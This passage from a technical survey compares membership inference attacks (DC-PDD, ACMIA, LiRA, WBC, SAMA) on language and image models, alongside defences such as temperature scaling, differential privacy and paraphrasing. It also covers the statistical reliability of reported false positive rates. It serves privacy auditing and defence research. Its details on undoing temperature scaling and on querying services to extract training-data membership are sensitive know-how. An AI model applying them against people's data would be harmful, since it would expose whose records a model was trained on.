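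| PatentMIA, Qwen1.5-14B | 0.599 / 15.9% | 0.637 / 16.3% | 0.630 / 14.1% | 0.689 / 27.1% |
| WikiMIA, OPT-6.7B | 0.625 / 13.0% | 0.674 / 16.6% | 0.692 / 21.5% | 0.677 / 18.0% |
| WikiMIA, Pythia-6.9B | 0.651 / 14.4% | 0.695 / 18.0% | 0.697 / 20.1% | 0.698 / 24.5% |
| WikiMIA, Llama-13B | 0.678 / 21.6% | 0.715 / 20.1% | 0.838 / 38.1% | 0.697 / 23.0% |
| WikiMIA, GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.707 / 18.0% | 0.756 / 21.6% | 0.754 / 24.5% | 0.766 / 31.7% |

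DC-PDD had the best AUC and TPR for five of the seven targets. It led most clearly on books and patents. On Llama-13B it did much worse than Min-K%++, and its AUC was also lower than plain Min-K%'s. The WikiMIA results are uncertain, because with 250 texts a 5% FPR allows only about six false positives.

An FPR of 5% is also too high for most accusations. If 1% of candidate book excerpts were members, only about 6% of the excerpts that DC-PDD flagged at this threshold would be members, even with a TPR of 33.6%.

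Results on BookMIA depend heavily on the target model. Shi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for Min-K% on the same books, using a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI later withdrew. Min-K% reached 0.639 on the version that Zhang and colleagues used.

### How much the frequencies contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested five values of the cap, and the value they used in the main comparison performed best on both BookMIA and PatentMIA. With the recommended cap of 0.01, the AUC on BookMIA falls from 0.725 to 0.676, barely above the 0.671 they measured for the lowercase correction.

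On PatentMIA, the cap accounts for nearly all the improvement. Raising it to 10, which leaves most token scores unchanged, lowers DC-PDD's AUC to 0.645 on Baichuan-13B and 0.619 on Qwen1.5-14B, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K%. Weighting confident predictions by rarity therefore did no better overall than Min-K%. The gain appeared only when the cap was low enough to make the score close to a count of the tokens that were not very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the cap but gives every token the same frequency, which would show how much the frequencies add.

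Their test of different corpora also suggests that the exact frequencies matter little. For Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.698 with 10 gigabytes of web text and 0.688 with 1 gigabyte. With legal documents it was 0.688 and 0.687, even though legal vocabulary is very different from Wikipedia's. They conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the choice of corpus. The small cap helps explain this. If a token with a frequency of 0.0001 were ten times as common in another corpus, its cut-off would only move from 0.11% to 0.14%.

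The corpus still has to be in the same language as the text. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* that the attacker also needs the target's tokenizer to count the right tokens.

### Later tests

Later researchers have reproduced some of the gains but not others. On PatentMIA, Zare Zade and colleagues measured a TPR at 5% FPR of 28.0% for DC-PDD and 17.3% for Min-K% on Baichuan-13B. On Qwen1.5-72B, which is much larger than the open models in the original tests, DC-PDD reached 11.0% and Min-K% reached 10.9%.

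*Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) reports results for DC-PDD with the recommended cap on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using 32-word WikiMIA texts. DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.674 and found 12.4% of members at 5% FPR. The raw loss did better on both measures, with 0.694 and 18.3%. DC-PDD may work poorly on short texts because a few unlikely tokens can change the average a lot.

Zare Zade and colleagues also used the MIMIR benchmark, which leaves out non-members that overlap too much with the training data. They tested a strict version, in which a non-member can share at most 20% of its seven-token sequences with members, and a looser one, in which it can share up to 80% of its 13-token sequences. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR for Pythia-12B.

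| Source and version | Raw loss | Min-K% | DC-PDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, strict | 62.3% | 64.2% | 79.9% |
| GitHub, loose | 40.6% | 40.6% | 41.9% |
| Wikipedia, strict | 24.4% | 25.7% | 28.8% |
| Wikipedia, loose | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| PubMed Central, strict | 33.0% | 35.2% | 37.5% |
| PubMed Central, loose | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

When the non-members are allowed to resemble the training data, DC-PDD's advantage over the raw loss shrinks from 17.6 percentage points to 1.3 on GitHub code and disappears on medical papers from PubMed Central.

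A correction based on token frequencies might also work only because members and non-members use different vocabulary. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested attacks on a benchmark that rules out most of this effect. They selected members of the OLMo 2 models' training data so that their overall token frequencies matched those of the non-members. A classifier that used only the words, not the language model, had an average AUC of 0.50. On pretraining data, DC-PDD had an average AUC of 0.61 across four model sizes, compared with 0.56 for the raw loss and 0.57 for Min-K%. Its gain over the raw loss was small but consistent, at 0.05 for every size. On data from later fine-tuning, DC-PDD did slightly worse than the raw loss, at 0.64 compared with 0.66.

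These gains do not carry over to strict thresholds. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) tested several attacks on the looser version of MIMIR. The table shows averages over seven sources, with the raw loss first and DC-PDD second.

| Pythia model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.518 / 0.520 | 2.5% / 2.3% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| 1.4B | 0.524 / 0.531 | 2.4% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 0.1% |
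| 2.8B | 0.535 / 0.545 | 3.7% / 2.1% | 1.2% / 0.1% |
| 6.9B | 0.534 / 0.543 | 2.5% / 2.3% | 0.8% / 0.2% |

DC-PDD had a slightly higher AUC than the raw loss for every model but found fewer members at both strict thresholds. Nearly all the difference comes from GitHub code. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the raw loss found 7.9% of the GitHub members at 0.1% FPR and DC-PDD found 0.3%. On the other six sources, neither found more than 0.3% for any model.

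The cap may be responsible, if Tao and Shokri used the recommended value. Every text whose tokens all reach the cap gets the same maximum score of 0.01, so DC-PDD cannot rank the most predictable texts against each other. A threshold at 0.1% FPR depends on that part of the ranking.

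## Temperature-scaled likelihoods

Token frequencies ignore context, and an attacker rarely has a good reference model for pretraining data. ACMIA (automatic calibration membership inference attack), by Zare Zade and colleagues, estimates difficulty from the target model itself. It compares the probability the model gives each token with the probability it would give that token at another temperature.

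### The target as its own reference

At a temperature of τ, a token's probability becomes

scaled probability = p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over the whole vocabulary)

where p is the ordinary probability at a temperature of 1. This is the same as dividing the logits by τ before the softmax. The simplest version of the attack, AC, is

AC = sign(1 − τ) × average of (log scaled probability − log p)

The average counts each distinct token only the first time it appears, as in DC-PDD. The sign is −1 for temperatures above 1 and +1 for temperatures below 1. Zare Zade and colleagues treat a temperature above 1 as imitating an underfitted model, whose predictions are all less confident, and a temperature below 1 as imitating an overfitted one. A text is more likely to be a member if the target gives it a higher probability than the underfitted copy does, or a lower probability than the overfitted copy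 does. With this choice of sign, a high score suggests membership in both cases.

Suppose the target gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2 and the only alternative 0.8. At a temperature of 2, we take the square roots, 0.447 and 0.894, and divide each by their sum. The actual token's probability rises to 0.33, so AC is −(log 0.33 − log 0.2), or −0.51. If five tokens have a probability of 0.2 each, the temperature changes nothing and AC is 0. If the actual token has 80 alternatives with a probability of 0.01 each, its probability falls to 0.05 and AC is 1.33.

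The raw loss is 1.61 in all three cases, but AC differs because it depends on how probable the actual token is compared with the alternatives. This corrects for the difficulty of predicting a token when many others are plausible. After "She was born in", hundreds of towns are possible, so even a good model gives the right one a low probability. The raw loss is then high, which suggests non-membership, but AC can still be high if the right town is more probable than the others.

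### DerivAC and NormAC

The second version, DerivAC, measures how quickly a token's log-probability changes as the temperature changes. Calculus gives an exact formula:

DerivAC = average of (token's logit − mean logit) / τ²

The mean weights each logit in the vocabulary by its token's scaled probability. At a temperature of 1, a token's contribution equals the entropy of the model's prediction minus the token's actual loss. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. At this temperature, DerivAC therefore has the same form as subtracting a reference model's score, except that the target model's own expected loss replaces the reference model's loss.

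Zare Zade and colleagues give DerivAC two opposite signs. In the main text, it is the log-probability at a slightly higher temperature minus the log-probability at τ, because they reason that a text is probably near a peak if its probability rises with temperature. But raising the temperature lowers the probability of a distribution's most likely token, so this version gives the best predictions the lowest scores. The appendix uses losses instead of log-probabilities in the same subtraction, which reverses the sign and gives the formula above. The appendix version agrees with AC, since adding it up over all temperatures between 1 and τ gives AC exactly. It also fits the reported results, where DerivAC and AC have almost the same AUC on every benchmark, whereas the opposite sign would turn an AUC of 0.81 into 0.19.

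The third version, NormAC, standardises each log-probability:

NormAC = average of (log scaled probability − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log scaled probability over the vocabulary, again weighted by the scaled probabilities. The table shows the value each version gives the token with a probability of 0.2, at a temperature of 2.

| Alternatives | Raw log-probability | Scaled probability | AC | DerivAC | NormAC |
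|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8 | −1.61 | 0.33 | −0.51 | −0.23 | −1.41 |
| Four at 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (σ = 0) |
| Eighty at 0.01 | −1.61 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 4.23 |

### The connection with Min-K%++

NormAC is closely related to Min-K%++, the later version of Min-K% Prob. Min-K%++ also subtracts the mean log-probability at each position and divides by the standard deviation, but always at a temperature of 1. It then averages only the lowest k% of these standardised scores.

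Standardising fixes a weakness of Min-K%, which gives every token with a probability of 0.2 the same score, whatever the alternatives. In Min-K%++, such a token scores −2 if there is one alternative with a probability of 0.8, and +2 if there are 80 alternatives with a probability of 0.01 each. Only the first case is a sign that the text was surprising given the model's predictions.

Apart from its rule about first occurrences, NormAC at a temperature of 1 is Min-K%++ without the selection of low-scoring tokens. If a text's four tokens have standardised scores of 2.0, 0.5, −0.3 and −2.0, NormAC averages them all and gets 0.05. Min-K%++ with k = 25 keeps only the lowest score, −2.0, so one surprising word can decide the result for a short text.

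### What the attacker has to see

An attacker who can see the target's whole probability distribution at every position can compute all three scores from one run of the model. With less access, the options are narrower:

| Score | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| AC | The actual tokens' probabilities at temperatures 1 and τ |
| DerivAC | The actual tokens' probabilities at two nearby temperatures |
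| NormAC | The full distribution at every position |
| AC or DerivAC over all tokens | The text's average loss at two temperatures |

An attacker using AC has to query the model for the actual token's temperature-scaled probability, because it depends on all the alternatives and can't be computed from the token's probability at a temperature of 1 alone. Zare Zade and colleagues say this is usually feasible through a commercial interface, because users can often set the temperature. The service must also score text that the user supplies and apply the chosen temperature to the probabilities it reports, not just to text generation.

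The last row of the table is for services that return only a total or average loss. With only that value, an attacker cannot leave out repeated tokens or run Min-K%, Min-K%++ or DC-PDD.

### Why the temperature has to be well above 1

Using the target as its own reference removes part of the membership effect, as using any IN model would, because the target has trained on its members.

Suppose training on the text raises the probability of the earlier token with 80 alternatives from 0.2 to 0.99, and the alternatives share the remaining 0.01 equally. The raw log-probability rises from −1.61 to −0.01, which is strong evidence of membership. But the model has also become much more certain, so its expected loss has fallen too. At a temperature of 1, the token's contribution to DerivAC drops from 2.40 to 0.09, and at a temperature of 2, AC drops from 1.33 to 0.63. At a temperature of 4, AC rises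 from 2.05 to 2.24, as it should when the model has been trained on the text.

A higher temperature helps because it makes the reference less like the target. At an extremely high temperature, every token has the same scaled probability, so AC ranks texts by their average log-probability, as the raw score does. The temperature controls how strongly AC corrects for the model's certainty, from a full correction near 1 to almost none at very high values.

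Across nine Chinese-capable models tested on PatentMIA, the best temperatures were about 2.1 to 2.6 for AC and NormAC, and about 1.6 to 1.9 for DerivAC. At these temperatures, strongly memorised tokens can still lose some of their signal, but smaller effects, which are more typical of pretraining, survive better. If training raises the token's probability only from 0.2 to 0.25, AC at a temperature of 2 rises from 1.33 to 1.42.

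Changing the temperature also provides no information about what other models would predict. AC therefore has the same weakness as DC-PDD on famous quotations and standard legal wording, because its score cannot show whether the model learned them from the disputed text or from many other texts.

### The argument from score matching

Zare Zade and colleagues derive the attack from a claim about where training examples lie on the model's probability landscape. They start from score matching, a method of fitting a probability distribution by looking at its slopes. Its objective is to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

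½ × (size of the slope)² + sum of the second derivatives

where the slope is the derivative of log p(x) with respect to the example x. Minimising the first term makes the landscape flat at each training example. Minimising the second makes it curve downwards in every direction. An example where both hold is at a local maximum, like the top of a hill. Zare Zade and colleagues conclude that members tend to be near local maxima. Rescaling with a temperature divides the first term by τ² and the second by τ, so they argue that the temperature can shift the emphasis from slope to curvature when non-members also lie near a peak.

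The argument has a large gap, because text is discrete. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so log p(x) has no slope with respect to the text. One could differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but training evaluates the model only at the vectors of real tokens and doesn't directly control log p(x) between them.

The derivation also wrongly treats score matching as another way to write maximum likelihood training, the method that language models use. A model that maximises likelihood on a finite data set need not minimise the score-matching objective, and statisticians use score matching mainly for models whose probabilities they cannot normalise.

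A discrete version of the idea is more plausible. A text is at a local maximum if replacing any one of its tokens makes it less probable. AC and NormAC come close to checking this because they compare each token with the alternatives at the same position, but they use only the text before that position. Replacing a token also changes the probability of everything after it. Mattern and colleagues' neighbour attack accounts for this by scoring the whole altered text. The case for ACMIA therefore depends on how well it works in tests.

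### Results on three benchmarks

Zare Zade and colleagues tested all three versions on PatentMIA, WikiMIA and MIMIR. The table shows their TPR at 5% FPR. The MIMIR rows are averages over several sources, under strict and loose limits on how much non-members may overlap with members.

| Benchmark and target | Raw loss | Min-K%++ | DC-PDD | AC | DerivAC | NormAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatentMIA, Baichuan-13B | 16.3% | 13.6% | 28.0% | 23.8% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
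| PatentMIA, Qwen1.5-32B | 17.0% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 29.7% | 30.6% | 24.7% |
| PatentMIA, Qwen1.5-72B | 10.8% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 33.0% | 33.6% | 25.7% |
| WikiMIA, OPT-6.7B | 12.9% | 23.7% | 19.4% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
| WikiMIA, GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 24.5% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| MIMIR strict, Pythia-12B | 43.7% | 31.3% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 54.6% | 54.3% |
| MIMIR loose, Pythia-12B | 10.3% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

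The largest gain was on Qwen1.5-72B, where DerivAC found three times as many members as the raw loss. Its AUC was 0.814, compared with 0.547 for the raw loss and 0.614 for DC-PDD. The raw loss and DC-PDD both did worse on this model than on the 32-billion-parameter version, while AC and DerivAC did better. On Baichuan-13B, DC-PDD found more members than any version of ACMIA, but its AUC was lower than NormAC's (0.700 compared with 0.765).

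On the loose version of MIMIR, the most demanding comparison, ACMIA's average TPR was about three percentage points higher than the raw loss's but only about one point higher than Min-K%++'s. The gain came mostly from ordinary text. The TPR rose from 5.0% with the raw loss to 11.1% with DerivAC on Wikipedia and from 5.3% to 8.6% on PubMed Central, but it hardly changed on GitHub code.

Subtracting the loss of a separate reference model, a much smaller Pythia model, gave an AUC of 0.630 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.604 for DerivAC. But at 5% FPR this method detected only 5.5% of the members, about half as many as DerivAC.

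Zare Zade and colleagues also measured each attack's false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags, when its threshold is loose enough to find 95% of members. On Qwen1.5-72B, the FPR was 95.7% for the raw loss (slightly worse than guessing), 66.1% for DerivAC and 61.2% for NormAC. NormAC can therefore rule out nearly 40% of non-members at the bottom of the ranking while losing 5% of members, but an accusation depends on the top of the ranking, where DerivAC did better.

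NormAC did much better than Min-K%++ in several of these tests, even though both standardise each token in nearly the same way. On Qwen1.5-72B, NormAC's AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.651 for Min-K%++. The two attacks differ in temperature, choice of tokens and treatment of repeated tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. The exact temperature may matter little, since the AUC of all three versions stayed high over a broad range of temperatures, both on WikiMIA with GPT-NeoX-20B and on PatentMIA with Qwen1.5-32B.

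### Tuning and strict thresholds

For each data set, Zare Zade and colleagues used examples with known membership to choose the best temperature. They do not report keeping these examples separate from the ones they tested on. Tuning one number on thousands of PatentMIA excerpts is unlikely to inflate the results much, but it could inflate them more on WikiMIA, which is far smaller. The comparison may still be fair, because Min-K% and DC-PDD also have settings to tune.

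A real attacker may not know any members of a closed model's training data, but tuning the temperature on an open model could help. The best temperatures for PatentMIA varied little between models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the chosen value might transfer. Nobody knows in advance whether it would transfer to a model with very different training data.

The lowest FPR in these experiments is 5%, and the improvement could disappear at lower FPRs, as DC-PDD's did on MIMIR. ACMIA has no cap that gives many texts the same maximum score, so it may not fail in the same way, but this needs testing. Some of the gain on PatentMIA and WikiMIA may also reflect when the texts were written.

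### Overconfidence on members

Developers, too, can use temperature to change what the target reveals. The usual argument for why this might help is that overconfident models seem to leak more. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed this connection mathematically in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*.

They imagine an attacker who trains so many reference models that the distribution of the target's output on an example is known exactly, both with and without that example in the training data. They assume that these outputs follow Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities. Three quantities then determine how well the attack works:

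- **Data uncertainty** is 1 − p*, where p* is the true probability of the example's label. It is high for a blurred photograph that could show several things.
- **Model uncertainty** is how much the output varies because the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data.
- **Relative calibration error**, Δ, is how far the average confidence of IN models exceeds the truth: (average IN confidence − p*) / p*.

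Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, from how different the IN and OUT distributions are. The limit rises with Δ and falls as either kind of uncertainty increases. They find the same trends when they compute the advantage directly from the assumed distributions, including at 0.1% FPR.

For example, suppose p* is 0.5 and the attacker sees only the probability of the correct label. OUT models then have an average confidence of 0.5, because the analysis assumes that their average confidence equals p*.

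| Average confidence of IN models | Model uncertainty | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Δ = 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 0.75 (Δ = 0.5) | 0.25 | 5.4% |
| 0.60 (Δ = 0.2) | 0.05 | 1.7% |

The first row uses the values that Zhu and colleagues chose for most of their calculations. With these values, the best threshold has an advantage of about 0.18, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 59%. Their simplest upper limit on the advantage is 0.46, so it is useful for predicting trends but too loose to estimate how much a particular model leaks.

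Much of the effect of Δ follows from its definition, so it is only partly a finding about confidence calibration. OUT models have an average confidence of p* in this analysis, so Δ is the relative difference between IN and OUT confidence, which is the membership effect. If Δ is zero, the two distributions are identical and no attack can work. The analysis therefore shows that overconfidence on an example is dangerous when it comes from training on that example. It does not cover a model that is equally overconfident on members and non-members.

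The effect of data uncertainty also depends on holding Δ fixed, but in practice Δ changes with data uncertainty. If the true probability of the label is 0.95, IN confidence can exceed it by at most about 5%, so Δ must be small. If an image is mislabelled, p* may be near zero while a model that memorised the image is almost certain of the wrong label, which makes Δ very large. Mislabelled images can therefore be the easiest members to detect, even though data uncertainty protects members when Δ is fixed.

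Training set size can similarly affect attacks in two opposing ways. Zhu and colleagues associate small training sets with more model uncertainty, and therefore weaker attacks. But a model usually overfits a small training set more, which raises Δ and helps the attacker. In the fine-tuning experiments on language models, more training data made members harder to detect, which suggests that the effect of overfitting can be larger.

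To check the Dirichlet assumption, they fitted Dirichlet distributions to the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 4,000 images and a classifier for another image data set. The fit was close, which supports the general shape of the distributions. However, they pooled the outputs for many images of one class, so the check doesn't test the assumption LiRA relies on most, which is about how the output for a single image varies between models.

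### A fixed temperature on the target

Calibrating a model with a single temperature corrects its confidence on new examples but does not make members look like non-members.

Suppose a classifier is right on all its training images (members) and on 80% of new images (non-members), with an average confidence of 99% on members and 95% on non-members. A temperature that lowers the confidence on non-members to 80% might lower the confidence on members to 92%. The model is now well calibrated for non-members, but the difference in confidence between the groups has grown from 4 percentage points to 12. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, reducing Δ means lowering the confidence on members without changing the confidence on non-members, which a single temperature for every input can't do.

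Temperature scaling never changes the model's top prediction, so it does not affect attacks that rely only on the predicted label. These include the gap attack, which checks only whether the prediction is correct, and attacks that measure how far an input has to change before the predicted label changes.

LiRA is also unaffected in a two-class problem if the attacker applies the same temperature to the reference models, because dividing the logits by T divides the log odds by exactly T. Suppose the target's log odds are 4.5 on an example, and the OUT models have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At a temperature of 2, these become 2.25, 1 and 0.5. The target is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in both cases. The scaling works as a defence only against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and who would therefore compare 2.25 with the original mean of 2 and see almost no evidence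 of membership.

With more than two classes, the scaled probability of the correct label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, as the example with 80 alternatives showed. Changing the temperature can therefore change the ranking of examples by raw loss, but it does not necessarily weaken the attack. It may strengthen it, since the comparison of two temperatures in ACMIA provides extra information. A service that lets users choose the temperature gives an attacker what they need to use AC.

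### When an attacker can undo the scaling

An attacker who sees all the scaled probabilities and knows the temperature can recover the original ones by raising each to the power T and dividing by the total:

original probability of class k = q_k^T / (sum of q^T over all classes)

Suppose the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the developer releases 0.703, 0.222 and 0.074. Squaring these gives 0.495, 0.049 and 0.005. Dividing by their total of 0.55 recovers the original probabilities, so the scaling has removed no information.

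Keeping the temperature secret adds little protection if it is the same for every input. The attacker can estimate that single value from known non-members by finding the temperature at which the target's average confidence on them matches that of the reference models. The estimate doesn't have to be perfect, because an error affects every example in the same direction.

Less complete outputs are harder to reverse:

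- **Only the correct label's probability.** A scaled value of 0.33 at a temperature of 2 could come from an original probability of 0.2 with one alternative at 0.8, or from three equally likely classes at 0.33. The attacker can't tell which.
- **Only the most likely few classes.** The attacker can recover the ratio between any two listed probabilities. In the example above, 0.703 / 0.222 is 3.16, and squaring it gives 10, the ratio of 0.90 to 0.09. The original values also depend on the classes that are not listed.
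- **Rounded probabilities.** At a temperature of 0.5, the same three probabilities become 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.0001. If the developer rounds them to two decimal places, the third becomes zero and the attacker can't restore it.
- **A secret temperature that changes between inputs.** The attacker would have to estimate a new value for each example, and a wrong estimate could look like a membership effect.

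In each case, the protection comes from what the developer withholds, rounds or randomises. Zhu and colleagues' analysis also finds that an attacker does best with the full set of probabilities, less well with only the correct label's probability, and worst with only a list of the labels whose probability exceeds some threshold. The gap between the limits they derive for the first two grows with the number of classes. For lists of labels in a ten-class problem, the attack was strongest at a threshold of 0.6. At thresholds near 0 or 1, the list contained every label or none, so it was useless to the attacker and to everyone else.

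### Attacks that count wins

Applying a temperature to the target alone may change the result of WBC, the attack by Chen and colleagues that counts the short windows of text in which the target has a lower loss than its base model, because it may change the sign of the difference between the two losses. Chen and colleagues point out that WBC's sign test gives the same result after any monotone transformation, for example when both losses are in bits instead of natural units. But that applies only if the transformation preserves the sign of the difference.

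Suppose the fine-tuned target gives a token a probability of 0.6 and 40 alternatives 0.01 each, while the base model gives the token 0.5 and 50 alternatives 0.01 each. The target's loss on the token is 0.51, lower than the base model's 0.69. If the developer applies a temperature of 2 to the target, its probability for the token falls to 0.16 and its loss rises to 1.82. The base model then has the lower loss, although the temperature did not change what the target had learned.

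The attacker can restore the comparison by applying the same temperature to the base model, which raises its loss to 2.09. WBC assumes that the attacker sees only the target's loss on each actual token, but the base model is usually public, so the attacker can run it at any temperature.

An attacker with more access can undo the scaling directly. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAMA, an attack on models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. SAMA masks different parts of a text, compares the target's losses with a reference model's on small random groups of the masked tokens, and counts how often the target's loss is lower. The attacker in this setting can obtain the full distribution or the logits at each masked position. A temperature applied later doesn't change the logits,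 and an attacker who has the full distribution can reverse any fixed temperature.

### Defences applied during training

An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore any temperature the developer chose, and fine-tuned models are often public. The defences that Chen and colleagues tested against WBC change the training itself, so that the weights reveal less about the training data. The table adds stricter privacy settings and their effect on perplexity (lower is better) to the earlier results for the Khan Academy texts.

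| Training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.837 | 14.6% | 2.6% | 3.49 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.751 | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 0.674 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 4.68 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.561 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 4.77 |
| LoRA with the fewest trainable parameters | 0.578 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 3.93 |
| Paraphrasing influential texts (SOFT) | 0.494 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 3.48 |

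Lowering ε from 4 to 1 increased perplexity only slightly but removed most of the remaining leakage. SOFT didn't increase perplexity, but it has no formal guarantee, and an attack designed for paraphrased training data might do better against it. LoRA's protection is also uncertain, since Chen and colleagues cite other work suggesting that it isn't a robust defence when the compared models are equally useful.

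## Whether a reported false positive rate holds in use

An attacker needs a threshold to decide from a membership score whether an example was in the training data. Calibration can improve the ranking of examples, but it doesn't set the threshold. To report a TPR at 0.1% FPR, researchers usually take the target model's scores on examples whose membership they know and pick the threshold that one non-member in a thousand exceeds, so the FPR on those examples is 0.1% by construction.

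A real attacker doesn't have membership labels for the target, so they must estimate the threshold. They can train reference models, whose members they know, and reuse the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on them. They can also set the threshold by scoring examples that the target cannot have trained on, such as text written after its release. The false positive rate will be right only if the reference models behave like the target, or if the known non-members resemble the disputed examples.

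### How many non-members a low rate requires

Even with a perfectly matched test set, the measured FPR has sampling error. Suppose an attacker fixes a threshold in advance and tests it on 1,000 new non-members, and one scores above it. The measured FPR is 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

| Non-members tested | False positives | 95% confidence interval for the FPR |
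|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

If 1% of candidates are members and the attack finds 5% of those members, the interval in the first row corresponds to a precision between 8% and 95%.

If an attacker sets the threshold at the highest score among 1,000 known non-members, the false positive rate on new non-members from the same source will average 0.1%. But there is a 37% chance that the rate is above 0.1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 0.2%.

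If an attack produces no false positives in tests on n non-members, we can say with 95% confidence that its FPR is below about 3/n. One of the earlier examples required an FPR of one in 38,000 to reach 95% precision. To establish an FPR that low, an attacker would have to test about 114,000 non-members without a single false positive.

These calculations assume that the non-members are independent. The BookMIA excerpts come from only 100 books, and excerpts from the same book tend to have similar scores, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent excerpts.

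### LiRA with realistic thresholds

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tests how well thresholds transfer from reference models to a target. The researchers trained 256 models for each combination of data set and training method. Each model in turn served as the target, and the attacker used the median of the thresholds that gave the desired false positive rate on the other 255. The researchers calculated precision for candidate pools in which 50%, 10% or 1% of the examples were members.

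They also varied how much the target models overfit. The first training method copied Carlini and colleagues' set-up. On CIFAR-10, it produced an average loss 71 times as high on new images as on training images, although accuracy differed by only 6 percentage points. The second method added standard precautions, such as more varied changes to the training images and stronger penalties on large weights, which cut the ratio to 1.9. The third also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, and its ratio was 1.4.

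The table shows the results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with thresholds meant to give a 0.1% FPR. The FPR column gives the mean and standard deviation over the targets.

| Training | Accuracy on new images | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.2% | 0.10% ± 0.02 | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 0.19% ± 0.87 | 73% | 22% |
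| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.6% | 0.11% ± 0.06 | 37% | 5% |

The precautions made the CIFAR-10 classifier slightly more accurate and removed most of what LiRA could detect. On CIFAR-100 and a set of purchase records, they lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points unless the model was also pretrained. Across 41 configurations, LiRA's TPR rose with the ratio of test loss to training loss, which a developer can compute without running an attack.

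The researchers also tried a much stricter FPR of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate corresponds to 0.25 false positives. A threshold set on the target's own scores therefore allowed none, and precision was 100% whatever the share of members. But zero false positives among 25,000 non-members is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.012%, twelve times the stated rate.

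With thresholds from the other models and 1% members, average precision was 95% for the original set-up, 67% with less overfitting and 49% with pretraining. The 67% figure is misleading because the FPR averaged 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%, so a few targets must have had a very high FPR while most had almost none. An attacker cannot tell in advance which kind of target they have. Precision calculated from the average TPR of 0.224% and the average FPR is about 6%.

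Sharing one variance across all examples made the thresholds more stable. On the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models, it lowered the average FPR to 0.002% and raised the TPR to 0.636%. Estimating a variance for each example usually works better with this many reference models, but that finding comes mostly from tests that set thresholds on the target model.

### Agreement between runs

An accusation would also be more convincing if a second attacker, using the same method, flagged the same examples. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. For each run, they listed the images that LiRA detected in at least one of the models trained on them. At the 0.001% threshold, two lists shared about half of their combined images, and 367 of the 4,833 images that appeared on any list (7.6%) appeared on all 12. At the 0.1% threshold, two lists shared 52% of their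 combined images, and 15% of all listed images appeared on all 12.

The 12-run figure looks worse than the pairwise one partly because all the runs are less likely to agree as more are added. The targets also changed from run to run, so two attackers who examined the same target would probably agree more often.

The scores were more stable than the lists. When the researchers ranked images by the gap between their typical scores in models that had trained on them and models that hadn't, two runs shared an average of 330 of their top 500 images. About 90% of the images that were in one run's top 1% but not another's were still in the other run's top 6%, so most disagreements were about images close to the cut-off. This makes the scores more useful to an auditor who wants to know roughly which data is most exposed than to someone who needs to be right about whether a model trained on a particular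 image.

### One threshold, different error rates

Researchers commonly pool the scores of many examples and models and apply one threshold to them all. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) that the pooled false positive rate is the average of the individual examples' rates, which can differ widely.

Suppose that one example in six is sensitive, meaning that training on it raises its log odds by 2 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for the rest. An attacker flags an example if LiRA's log likelihood ratio is above 3. Sensitive non-members exceed this threshold 0.62% of the time, and the other examples practically never do, whether or not they are members. The reported FPR, which pools all non-members, is therefore about 0.1%, but people whose records are sensitive face a rate six times as high.

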